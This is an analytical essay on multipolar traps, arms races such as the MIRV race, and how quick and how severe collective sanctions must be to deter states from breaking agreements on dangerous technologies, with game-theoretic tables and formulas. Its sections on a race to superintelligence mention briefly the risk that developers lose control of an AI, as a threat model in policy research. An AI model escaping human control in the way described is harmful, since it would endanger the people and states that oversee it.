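# Collective sanctions and the problem of defection from international agreements on dangerous technologies

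## What is a multipolar trap between states?

A multipolar trap is a situation in which several competitors each act sensibly for themselves but together produce an outcome that all of them would rather avoid and none can escape alone. Between states, the usual example is an arms race, such as the one over MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which are nuclear warheads carried on a single missile but aimed at separate targets. By 1970 the United States had MIRVs ready to deploy and the Soviet Union had not begun testing any, according to the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, then Soviet ambassador in Washington, as reported in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) on the nuclear-policy blog Arms Control Wonk. The Americans deployed theirs, the Soviets followed, and both soon had extensive MIRVed forces (Potter, 1977). Henry Kissinger, who was President Nixon's national security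 adviser when the United States chose to deploy, told the Senate in 1979 that if MIRVs could have been avoided, "we would both be better off".

In July 1970 Kissinger warned Nixon in a memo that America's land-based missiles would be vulnerable once the Soviets had MIRVs too. One missile with several accurate warheads can destroy several missiles in their silos, which gives an advantage to whoever fires first. The US Department of Defense estimates in its official history that a couple of hundred large Soviet missiles could have destroyed the most accurate American land-based ones in a surprise attack. The United States went ahead with MIRVs anyway. The Soviets were adding 200 to 300 new missiles a year, and Kissinger regarded MIRVs as the counterweight. Supporters of the programme also argued that Moscow was already moving towards MIRVs. The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon describes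 in *Why MIRV?* how they treated Soviet tests of a cruder multiple warhead as proof that Moscow had made that step, which it had not.

Scholars dispute whether both governments wanted to avoid the outcome. In a chapter of *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (2016, edited by Krepon, Wheeler and Mason), Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that Washington had its own reasons to want accurate multiple warheads, which were to reassure allies, guard against nuclear blackmail and limit the damage in a war. In the same volume, Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin hold that early limits on MIRVs would have made the rivalry far less intense and dangerous. If one side prefers racing over mutual restraint, no agreement can help. Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls that situation Deadlock and advises analysts to consider it before they puzzle over missed chances to cooperate. MIRVs look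 like a trap when viewed from 1979, but rather less so from 1970, when the Nixon administration hoped to restore American superiority and, according to the historical paper *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, misjudged how fast the Soviets would catch up.

Getting out of the trap took decades. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, the United States limited its ten-warhead Peacekeeper force to 50 missiles in the 1980s and withdrew the last one only in 2005. By 2016 China had begun to put multiple warheads on its own missiles, and Krepon and colleagues expected India and Pakistan to follow.

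### Where the term comes from

The phrase seems to originate in Scott Alexander's blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which describes a pattern common to arms races and many other cases. Competitors can gain an edge by giving up something they value. Those who do so prosper, and under intense competition those who refuse drop out. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are about the same as before, and all are worse off. Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes on catastrophic risk, later used the term often. The EA Crux Project's *Multipolar Trap* attributes a similar definition to him, in which rational agents pursue their own advantage and arrive at a result that is bad for all of them.

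Some readers have complained that the multipolar trap is an old idea under a new name, and they are mostly right. Second Renaissance's glossary entry *Multipolar trap* treats it as seemingly identical to the collective action problem, in which a group would gain if everyone contributed but each member does better by leaving the work to the rest. Alexander's own examples include a polluted lake, which is a standard collective action problem, and traps are analysed with the tools of the older theory. The newer term adds an emphasis on elimination. A state that holds back from a decisive weapon while its rival builds one may not survive to change its policy, whereas a householder who pays for the local park when the neighbours do not loses only money.

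### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the trap is a game about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. So both inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. The same model applies to two states deciding whether to build a weapon, with building in place of informing. A state that builds the weapon while the other holds back is defecting, which means breaking an agreement, or refusing restraint that others observe, to gain an advantage. Payoffs are in arbitrary units, and higher is better.

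| | State B holds back | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| State A builds | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B holds back, A scores 3 by holding back too and 5 by building. If B builds, A scores 0 by holding back and 1 by building. Building is better for A in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so they finish with 1 each when they could have had 3. Neither can fix this alone, because a state that stops while the other continues drops from 1 to 0. Oye notes that if the two play only once, only the order of the four scores matters. If they play repeatedly, the sizes of the scores matter too, because a state that defects risks losing gains in later rounds.

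Officials have reasoned similarly. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built, but would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the two lines would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. The memorandum recommended building the railway, and its author never considered the fourth possibility, that neither side would build.

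### What changes when the players are states

Two firms in this position could sign a contract and have a court enforce it, but states have no such court. Oye argues that a state cannot give final control of its conduct to a higher authority, so it cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises. Its current leaders also cannot bind their successors, and a neighbour that is content now may not be in ten years.

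Goodwill therefore does less to sustain cooperation between states than between individuals. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that cooperation can win if people are even slightly less than wholly selfish. But states can end up in a race even if none of them is selfish. Jervis illustrates this with an assurance game, in which every player most prefers mutual restraint but still defects if it doubts that the others will show it.

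The 0 in the table may also understate the loss. Jervis thinks that the fear of being exploited drives states apart more strongly than anything else, and that international life is tolerable partly because states are hard to destroy. A state that can withstand being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding. American officials disagreed about how bad the 0 would be when they debated the hydrogen bomb after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. An Atomic Energy Commission memorandum in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* credited the bomb with the power to obliterate 100 square miles or more. Opponents of a crash programme to build it thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviets took the lead. Advocates thought that if the Soviets got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

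States also compare themselves with each other, because wealth that a rival gains from an agreement may later pay for its army. Jervis advises states to make cooperation more rewarding for the other side, but concedes in a footnote that this advice assumes the reward will not make the other side more dangerous.

The table can show how such rivalry affects a bargain. If each state subtracts half of its rival's score from its own, mutual restraint falls from 3 to 1.5 and mutual building from 1 to 0.5. Building alone stays at 5, while holding back alone falls to −2.5. The gain from an agreement therefore drops from 2 points to 1, and the reward for breaking it rises from 2 points to 3.5. If each state subtracts all of its rival's score, mutual restraint and mutual building both come to 0, so neither state gains from an agreement.

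### The security dilemma

This can happen without an aggressor. In a security dilemma, what one state does to feel safer makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. Bars on a householder's windows, by contrast, add security without threatening the neighbors. Before 1914, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough to do that could also block German trade and cut off German colonies. Jervis observes that the British often overlooked this threat, which the Germans recognized.

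Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. He divides this into two practical questions: whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on attacking forces, and whether, with the forces it already has, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. The second variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm without alarming its neighbours, and a state planning an attack reveals its intention by the weapons it buys. Together, the two variables produce four possible worlds.

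| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | Doubly dangerous: arms races, and reasons to strike first | A dilemma, but states may be secure at the same time |
| Offensive and defensive weapons look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; its preparation gives warning | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world, even though trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured the defence. Governments that understood this would have dug in at home, but Europe's leaders believed that attackers had the advantage, and that belief was enough to set off a race to mobilise.

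MIRVs pushed the superpowers towards the same situation. When each missile carried one warhead, an attacker had to use more than one missile to destroy one of the defender's, so there was little point in striking first. With several accurate warheads, a single missile could destroy more than one of the defender's. Land-based missiles can serve for either retaliation or surprise attack, so neither side could tell the other's purpose from its arsenal. Jervis warned that relying on MIRVed land-based missiles could recreate the worst of his four worlds. He contrasted them with submarine-based missiles, which are of little use against other submarines, so one side can build more without forcing the other to respond.

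Telling offensive weapons from defensive ones is the harder test to apply. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that the answer depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at, and the delegates spent much of their time on the question. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that many cases are still clear even if some are not. Jervis leans towards Simon's view, though he grants that the answer often depends on how and where a weapon is used. For example, German tanks broke through in France in 1940, but French tanks could have cut them off if they had been properly concentrated in reserve.

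### Collective sanctions

States have no court above them, so they must rely on one another to enforce rules. Collective sanctions are penalties that many states impose jointly on a state that breaks a rule. The most extreme form is a total economic cutoff, which ends all or nearly all trade, finance and travel with the violator. A related idea is collective security, under which many states promise to aid any one of them that is attacked. Jervis reasons that if states fully trusted such a system, none would want an army. He considers the security dilemma insoluble when each state fears that others will join the attacker.

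In law and sociology, "collective sanctions" often means punishing a whole group for what one member did, as when a teacher keeps the class in because one pupil threw something. In sanctions between states, however, the group punishes the member that broke the rule. The two can be hard to separate in practice, because a cutoff aimed at a government also harms millions of people who had no say in its weapons programme. That harm is a serious drawback of sanctions, but the justification for them does not depend on those people being guilty.

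Joint punishment can keep almost any rule in place, good or bad. Alexander describes an invented country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must unite to kill anyone who disobeys or fails to help enforce the rule. Everyone hates the rule but complies, and it survives because those who refuse to punish others become targets themselves. A coalition of states would need some substitute for this threat to keep its members punishing defectors.

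### What an agreement has to solve

An agreement that raises two states' payoffs from 1 each to 3 each must settle its terms, how to detect violations and how to punish them. The MIRV talks never got as far as punishment. The immediate obstacle was the terms, because the United States was ahead. By Dobrynin's account, Kissinger joked that the Soviets were smart to propose a ban on something they lacked and the Americans already had. The Nixon administration demanded on-site inspections, limits on Soviet air-defence missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars. Arms Control Wonk describes this package as one the Kremlin could not accept. The 1972 accords severely limited missile defences but did not restrict MIRVs.

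The difficulty of detection was a real obstacle as well as a convenient one. Potter reported a common assumption that neither side could be confident the other had dismantled its MIRVs unless inspectors examined the missiles at close range with a radiation detector. Neither superpower seemed likely to admit such inspectors. Jervis expects inspection to help a good deal when each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, because inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of new ones. But it cannot establish what a government will want in five years.

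Punishment has to change a state's calculation before it decides whether to break a pact. In the table, a state that breaks a pact alone gets 5 points instead of 3, so a penalty it considers certain must take away more than 2 points, and one it considers uncertain must take away more still. Other states have to impose the penalty, at some loss to themselves, before the violator has a weapon that protects it from punishment.

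## Is a race for a dangerous technology really a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state benefits from being the only one to build the weapon. That is a fair assumption for missiles, which mainly endanger the states they are aimed at. But some technologies could also ruin the state that builds them. An engineered virus can escape from its laboratory, and many AI researchers fear that developers could lose control of a superintelligence, an AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Whether a race for such a technology is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely each state thinks such a catastrophe is.

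Suppose racing carries some chance of a catastrophe that would take 20 points from every state, and that the chance is the same whether one state races or both do. A 5% chance then lowers each state's expected payoff by 1 point in every outcome except mutual restraint, and a 20% chance lowers it by 4.

| | A's score, no catastrophe possible | A's score, 5% chance | A's score, 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
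| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A races alone | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Both race | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | −1 | −4 |

At 5%, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone gives A 4 points, against 3 for mutual restraint, and if B races, A does better by racing too. At 20%, racing alone gives A only 1 point, so A would rather hold back as long as B does, which makes it an assurance game. The game changes at 10%, where racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3.

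Even at 20%, A still races if B does, because −3 is better than −4. A faces the same risk of catastrophe either way, and racing at least keeps it from falling behind. This assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If A's entry raised the chance of catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points, the added risk would outweigh the 1 point A gains by racing, and A would hold back even if B raced.

### Verification or punishment

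In an assurance game, the main obstacle to an agreement is doubt about whether the other side will hold back. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to do the same. At 11%, A would need to be more than 83% sure. Inspections that raise both states' confidence above the relevant threshold can be enough to sustain the agreement.

Inspections alone do not solve a prisoner's dilemma. At 5%, if A has proof that B is holding back, A knows it can gain a point by cheating. Inspections still matter, mostly because they let others punish a cheat. A guaranteed penalty of more than 1 point would make racing alone worth less than mutual restraint, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game. Penalties are also of some use in an assurance game, because a state has less reason to doubt a rival that would be punished for cheating.

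People who want to race often say, "If we don't build it, they will." *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, interprets this as a claim that AI is a prisoner's dilemma, and disputes it. In a true prisoner's dilemma, "we" would build it even if "they" did not. Anyone who sincerely says they would stop if the other side did too is describing an assurance game.

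### Would a race to superintelligence defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. For the sake of argument, they accept two beliefs that motivate calls for the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, act rationally and put their own survival first. They argue that anyone who holds these beliefs should expect a race to be disastrous, even for the likely winner.

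The case against racing to build superintelligence starts with the risk of war. An AI that could defeat a nuclear deterrent would look to China or Russia like a threat to their existence, so they might attack American data centres and chip factories before the United States finished building it. They could instead steal the research and keep pace, in which case the United States would have raced for nothing. If the project survived, its developers would still have to control the AI, and the race would have made that harder. Superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to catch up, which would also leave little time to learn how to control it. If the developers did control it, the few people in charge would hold the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier.

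Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game by giving each state 10 points if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do so. They conclude that even very imperfect verification could be enough, and they expect the huge data centres to be hard to hide. They also think an agreement would need little enforcement, because the prospect of war may be enough to deter racing. They doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake, and that doubt would apply to trade sanctions too.

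The payoffs are illustrative, however, and the paper takes no position on how likely loss of control is. One of its examples also fits its conclusion less well. In it, an American government on the verge of building a superintelligence puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%. The government also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and regards that as equally bad, so it goes ahead. An agreement could stop this government only if it reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%.

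The main objection to *The Manhattan Trap* is that leaders may not share its estimate of the danger. A president can believe that AI will decide who dominates the world and also that American engineers will keep it under control. Katzke and Futerman can reply that the danger of war depends on what Beijing believes, whatever Washington thinks. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. They think this complacency makes a preventive war less likely but also leads states to underestimate the risk of losing control. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore works better as an argument to put to leaders than as a forecast of what they will do.

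### How worried would leaders have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to calculate whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two states choose whether to pause or race. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing has none. If the states are evenly matched and fairly confident that superintelligence can be built, and a rival's victory is worth nothing to the loser, the formulas give three ranges, depending on how bad each state thinks losing control would be compared with how good a safe win would be.

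- Below about 1.6 times as bad, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does, because pausing leaves some chance that the winner will be a careful state.

The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper argues that governments are becoming more worried, and cites the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that followed. Most of that evidence predates Trump's return to office.

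The model also assumes that both states expect the same harm, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. This is a large omission, as the earlier table shows. Suppose A believes the chance of catastrophe is 20% and B believes it is 5%. B thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races. A expects this and races too, although by its own estimate the result is −3 instead of 3. One unworried state is enough to start the race, and inspections would only confirm A's fear that B is racing. To hold B back, others would have to change its mind about the danger or threaten it with a penalty worth more than 1 point. Collective sanctions would therefore matter most when states disagree about the danger.

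### More racers and better-informed racers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that no team can leave. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses only its level of safety, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

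A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards a rival if that rival wins safely. With full enmity, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. If teams have full enmity and capability ranges from 0 to 2, so that it can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution, the paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
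|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more knowledge of capabilities usually make the race more dangerous here. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that gambles is less likely to win against more rivals. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Halving it cuts the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%.

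The finding about knowledge is the less secure of the two. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes later modelling in which public knowledge of capabilities reduces the risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Even if Armstrong and colleagues are right, their result is not an argument against all verification. Inspectors enforcing a complete ban mainly need to find out whether a state is racing at all. Inspectors monitoring a slowdown, however, may learn how close the rivals are, which could be dangerous if the agreement later collapsed.

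Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows exactly how risky its shortcuts are. Disaster becomes more likely if leaders underestimate the risk. If the two teams with a 0% chance of disaster each believed that shortcuts were half as dangerous as they really are, the same reasoning implies that both would drop every precaution and disaster would be certain. Disbelief among leaders therefore weakens Katzke and Futerman's case for expecting restraint, but it strengthens Armstrong and colleagues' warning about racing.

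### What leaders said in 2026

Public statements are weak evidence of private beliefs, since a leader who feared AI might still play it down while bargaining, though Trump's have been consistent. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. The next day Trump told reporters in Ireland that unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He said there could be some guardrails, but that the United States was ahead and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins."

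A leader who sees a large prize and little danger is in a prisoner's dilemma at best. If he also expects to win, he may prefer the race to mutual restraint, which Oye calls Deadlock. Trump acknowledges some danger. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). In the same speech he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The next day he said that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on "some joint guardrails", without giving specifics, according to the L.A. Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026).

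David Sacks, one of Trump's top AI advisers, said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Players in an assurance game need trust and verification to cooperate. If their absence is Sacks's real objection, better inspections might answer it, but they would not if Washington would race even when it could verify that China had slowed down.

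Chinese officials talk more about cooperation. In July Xi said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The news site Common Dreams reported that the foreign ministry answered Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation, and vicious competition", and that the commerce ministry had accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony in AI". A country that is behind has an obvious interest in saying such things, whatever it thinks of the risk.

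Some of the dangers that Chinese officials name also would not make a state hold back. The Associated Press reports that Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, warned that AI could threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure, and singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Fear of a rival's AI gives a state a reason to build its own, and only fear of losing control of its own AI makes racing alone less attractive. Rendall and colleagues nonetheless doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they warn that American talk of a race could push it into one. But the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, although this doesn't show that the government has the same plan.

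The heads of American AI companies come closest to describing an assurance game. Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with his call to slow down. Amodei told CBS that the hardest part was deciding what to do if China did not honour a slowdown. He also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, and China's state-run *Global Times* called his remarks a "Cold War playbook". But these executives do not decide whether their country signs or keeps a treaty. If Trump's public view is his real one, the United States resembles the unworried state B, and even a frightened China would have reason to race.

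### When a weapon is not worth much

Biological weapons show another way out of a race. Britain abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s, and President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before a treaty banned them. Nixon said their consequences were "potentially uncontrollable", but his government also thought it had little need of them, because their effects were slow and hard to predict and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

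If building alone is worth 2 points in the table instead of 5, a state prefers mutual restraint even with no chance of catastrophe. If it also loses nothing by being unarmed when its rival is armed, it can give the weapon up without inspecting or punishing anyone. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, which suited states that did not want the weapons anyway. The Soviet Union, which valued them more, signed the convention but secretly kept its programme.

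## How quick and how severe must punishment be to deter a defector?

States that sign an arms agreement must repeatedly decide whether to keep it. A state that cheats may gain in the short term, but it then faces decades without its rivals' cooperation. The prospect of that loss can deter cheating even without sanctions, if rivals would detect the cheating soon and the state cares about the future.

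The shadow of the future is political scientists' term for the weight a state gives to later gains and losses. They measure it with a discount factor, d, between 0 and 1. If d is 0.9, a point in the next period is worth 0.9 points now, a point in the period after that is worth 0.81, and a point in every period, starting with this one, is worth 10 in total. A government's d is low if its leaders are impatient, expect to lose power, or think the agreement will soon stop mattering. A leader who cares only about her time in office, and has a one in five chance of losing office each year, has a d of at most 0.8.

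The calculations below use the same payoffs as before: 5 points for building alone (T), 3 for mutual restraint (R) and 1 for mutual building (P). All the numbers are illustrative, because real payoffs are unknown and governments' discount factors are very hard to measure. The results can therefore show which changes matter most, but not how large a real sanction should be.

### The detection lag

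Suppose a state cheats and the others need L periods to notice and respond. This delay is the detection lag. The cheat gets 5 points in each of those periods. Then the others go back to building, which cuts its score to 1, and impose a sanction that costs it a further S points in every period. In the simplest version the punishment never ends. The state complies if permanent restraint is worth at least as much as L good periods followed by permanent punishment:

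R/(1 − d) ≥ T(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) + d^L(P − S)/(1 − d)

Multiplying through by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P + S)

The left side is the value today of a point received L periods from now, when the punishment starts. The right side compares what the state gains by cheating with what it loses once the others respond. Without sanctions the right side is 2/4, so with a lag of one period the state complies if d is at least 0.50.

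| Detection lag | Least d, no sanction | Least d, sanction of 4 | Least d, sanction of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3 periods | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 10 periods | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

In this example, a fast response deters more than a heavy one. If the others take ten periods to respond, even a sanction of 12, four times what the state earns from mutual restraint, deters only states with a d of at least 0.81. If they take three periods, a d of 0.79 is enough without any sanction. The state collects its gains immediately and gives punishment less weight the longer it is delayed. Deterring a state with a d of 0.9 requires no sanction at lags of up to six periods, but it requires a sanction of about 1.7 at ten periods, 12 at twenty and 43 at thirty.

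Permanent punishment is a harsh assumption, because it gives a violator no reason to come back into compliance. Punishment can end earlier if detection is quick. At a d of 0.9, the others could deter cheating just by building again for two periods if the detection lag is one period, for five if it is three, and for 21 if it is six. At a lag of seven, even building forever would not be enough without an additional sanction.

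Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition, without the extra sanction, for two states that must first negotiate a deal and then keep it. He adds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more to gain by cheating. If restraint gave one state 4 points and the other 2, instead of 3 each, the second state would need a d of 0.91 at a lag of three periods, up from 0.79. A state that would suffer badly without an agreement will tolerate worse terms. But a treaty that freezes one great power's lead over another is lopsided in this way, and its members would have to detect cheating sooner or punish it more heavily.

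### When cheating may go unnoticed

A real violator does not know when others will find out. It might escape notice for decades, or an informer might expose it in the first month. Let m be the chance that others catch it in any one period. The cheat gets 5 points each period until that happens and 1 − S afterwards. If V is the total value of cheating, then

V = T + d[m(P − S)/(1 − d) + (1 − m)V]

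Cheating does not pay if V is no more than R/(1 − d), which requires

S ≥ (1 − d)(T − R)/(dm) − (R − P)

| Chance of catching a cheat each period | Average time until caught | Sanction needed at d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 periods | None |
| 10% | 10 periods | 0.2 |
| 5% | 20 periods | 2.4 |
| 2% | 50 periods | 9.1 |
| 1% | 100 periods | 20.2 |

As the chance of detection falls from 10% to 2%, the sanction needed to deter defection grows from a token amount to three times the value of mutual restraint. A coalition with poor intelligence would therefore have to threaten a far larger sanction than one with good intelligence, against a state that probably expects to go undetected.

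Uncertainty about when the others will respond helps to deter defection. If they always took exactly ten periods, the sanction would have to be 1.7. With a 10% chance of a response in each period, the average wait is also ten periods, but a sanction of 0.2 is enough. A state that faces this steady risk may lose everything in the first period, so it can't count on ten periods of gains as it could with a fixed delay. This is an argument for surprise inspections over scheduled ones, though how far inspectors could raise m or shorten the lag depends on the technology.

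The formula leaves out false alarms. If inspectors sometimes accuse a state that has complied, permanent punishment would eventually end an agreement that every state was keeping.

### When the defector might win outright

Punishment might come too late to hurt a state that had already gained a decisive advantage, a lead so large that others could no longer punish it or catch up. Fearon points out a similar problem in civil wars, where a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal and seizes the state can destroy its opponents or weaken them for good, leaving nobody able to retaliate.

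Let q be the chance that a violator gets that far before others stop it. It then enjoys W points in every period for ever, and W here is 10. If it fails, it gets 1 − S for ever. A very patient state hardly cares about the first few periods and compares only the long-run averages, so it complies if

R ≥ qW + (1 − q)(P − S)

which is the same as

S ≥ (qW + (1 − q)P − R)/(1 − q)

| Chance of escaping punishment (q) | Sanction needed |
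|---|---|
| 20% | None |
| 50% | 5 |
| 75% | 19 |
| 90% | 61 |
| 99% | 691 |

The figures rise so steeply because the sanction falls only on violators that fail. When q is 90%, the state has a one in ten chance of facing the sanction, so the other states must add ten points of sanction to offset each point of expected gain. As q approaches 100%, the sanction needed grows without limit.

Economic sanctions are limited because a coalition cannot take away more than the violator gets from dealing with it. If all of the violator's trade, finance and travel with the coalition is worth 5 points a period to it, a total cutoff deters it only when q, its chance of success, is 50% or less. If those dealings are worth 20 points, the cutoff works up to a q of about 76%. However much they are worth, a patient state will still defect if a permanent win is close enough to certain.

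Sanctions that start before a successful violator wins hurt it only until it wins. Suppose a state is sure to win ten periods after it breaks the agreement, and the others notice at once and punish it until then. If its discount factor d is 0.9, a sanction of about 1.7 per period is enough to deter it, because it heavily discounts a prize that far off. If d is 0.99, the sanction has to be about 64. A permanent prize therefore makes patient states the hardest to deter, although they are the easiest to deter in ordinary repeated play.

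A coalition in this position would do better to lower q and W than to raise S. Lowering q from 90% to 50% cuts the sanction needed from 61 to 5. q depends largely on whether others can discover a violation and stop it within the breakout time, the time a state needs to obtain the forbidden capability once it decides to violate. W depends on what leaders believe. If they thought winning was worth 4 points instead of 10, perhaps because they might lose control of the technology, the sanction needed at a q of 90% would fall from 61 to 7. If they thought it was worth less than 3, they would not want to win.

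### Patience and hard bargaining

Patience can also delay an agreement, even though it makes one easier to enforce. In Fearon's model, two states choose between two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out for its favourite, and both go without the benefits of an agreement until one gives in. A state that cares a great deal about the future has more reason to hold out. It gains more from winning, because it places more value on the years of better terms that follow, and it loses less by waiting, because a deal next year is worth nearly as much to it as a deal today.

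In one of Fearon's examples, the states discount the future by 10% a year and the losses from delay are large compared with what they are arguing over. They have about a 63% chance of settling within a year, and his formula gives an average wait of one year. The average wait rises to two years at a discount rate of 5%, and to ten years at 1%. These figures come from the slowest outcome the model allows.

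Fearon accepts the objection that negotiators can usually compromise, which a model with only two deals rules out. Standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement when states know each other's position and can make any offer. When states are unsure how badly the other side needs a deal, some models still predict quick agreement, while others predict delay because a state can hold out to prove that it does not need the deal much.

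Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. In a June 1955 memo, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output indefinitely. He concluded that America's greater military potential "gives the United States its maximum bargaining power", which it should not give up for little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had read this period as Deadlock, in which American officials preferred the race to any agreement they could imagine. Fearon thinks they were willing to endure the race until Moscow offered better terms. The memo supports him, but the two accounts are hard to tell apart from the outside because neither leads to a treaty.

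The broader evidence is thin. Fearon could not measure leaders' discount rates, so he compared agreements by how long states expect them to last. Border disputes and civil wars, whose settlements are expected to last for generations, often drag on, while governments agree quickly on short-lived matters such as joint intervention in currency markets. This fits the theory, but borders and constitutions also matter more than brief currency interventions, so people would fight harder over them anyway.

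If Fearon is right, a treaty with strong and lasting enforcement raises the stakes of the negotiation that creates it. In talks among many states, the others can threaten to sign without a country that holds out. France and Germany did this to Britain in the 1980s, raising the prospect of their own free trade area during talks on the Single European Act. The threat is empty against a state whose membership is essential, and an arms agreement is worth little without the leading powers.

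Patience may even lead states to fight instead of making a deal. In a 1995 model, Fearon considered a state that is strong now but expects to be weaker later. Its rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit that weakness, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage, especially if it cares a lot about the future.

Tingley tested this in *The Dark Side of the Future* with 72 students playing for money. One player offered the other a share of a pot that refilled each period. If the second player refused, both paid a fee and a lottery gave one of them the whole pot for the rest of the game. The second player had a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first period but only 30% from then on. The game had a 30% chance of continuing after each period for half of the students and a 70% chance for the other half. The theory predicts that the second player will accept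 a good first offer in the 30% game but refuse every first offer in the 70% game.

The students moved in that direction, but not very far. When they played the whole experiment a second time, they refused 63% of first offers in the long game and 51% in the short one, which is only weak evidence of a difference (p = 0.08). Over both repetitions the rates were 58% and 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result was clearer for generous offers of at least 70% of the pot, of which students in the second repetition refused 61% in the long game and 35% in the short one. Tingley attributes the stronger result in the second repetition to learning. Even so, students in the short game refused about a third of the generous offers, although the theory predicts that they would accept any offer of at least 73% of the pot.

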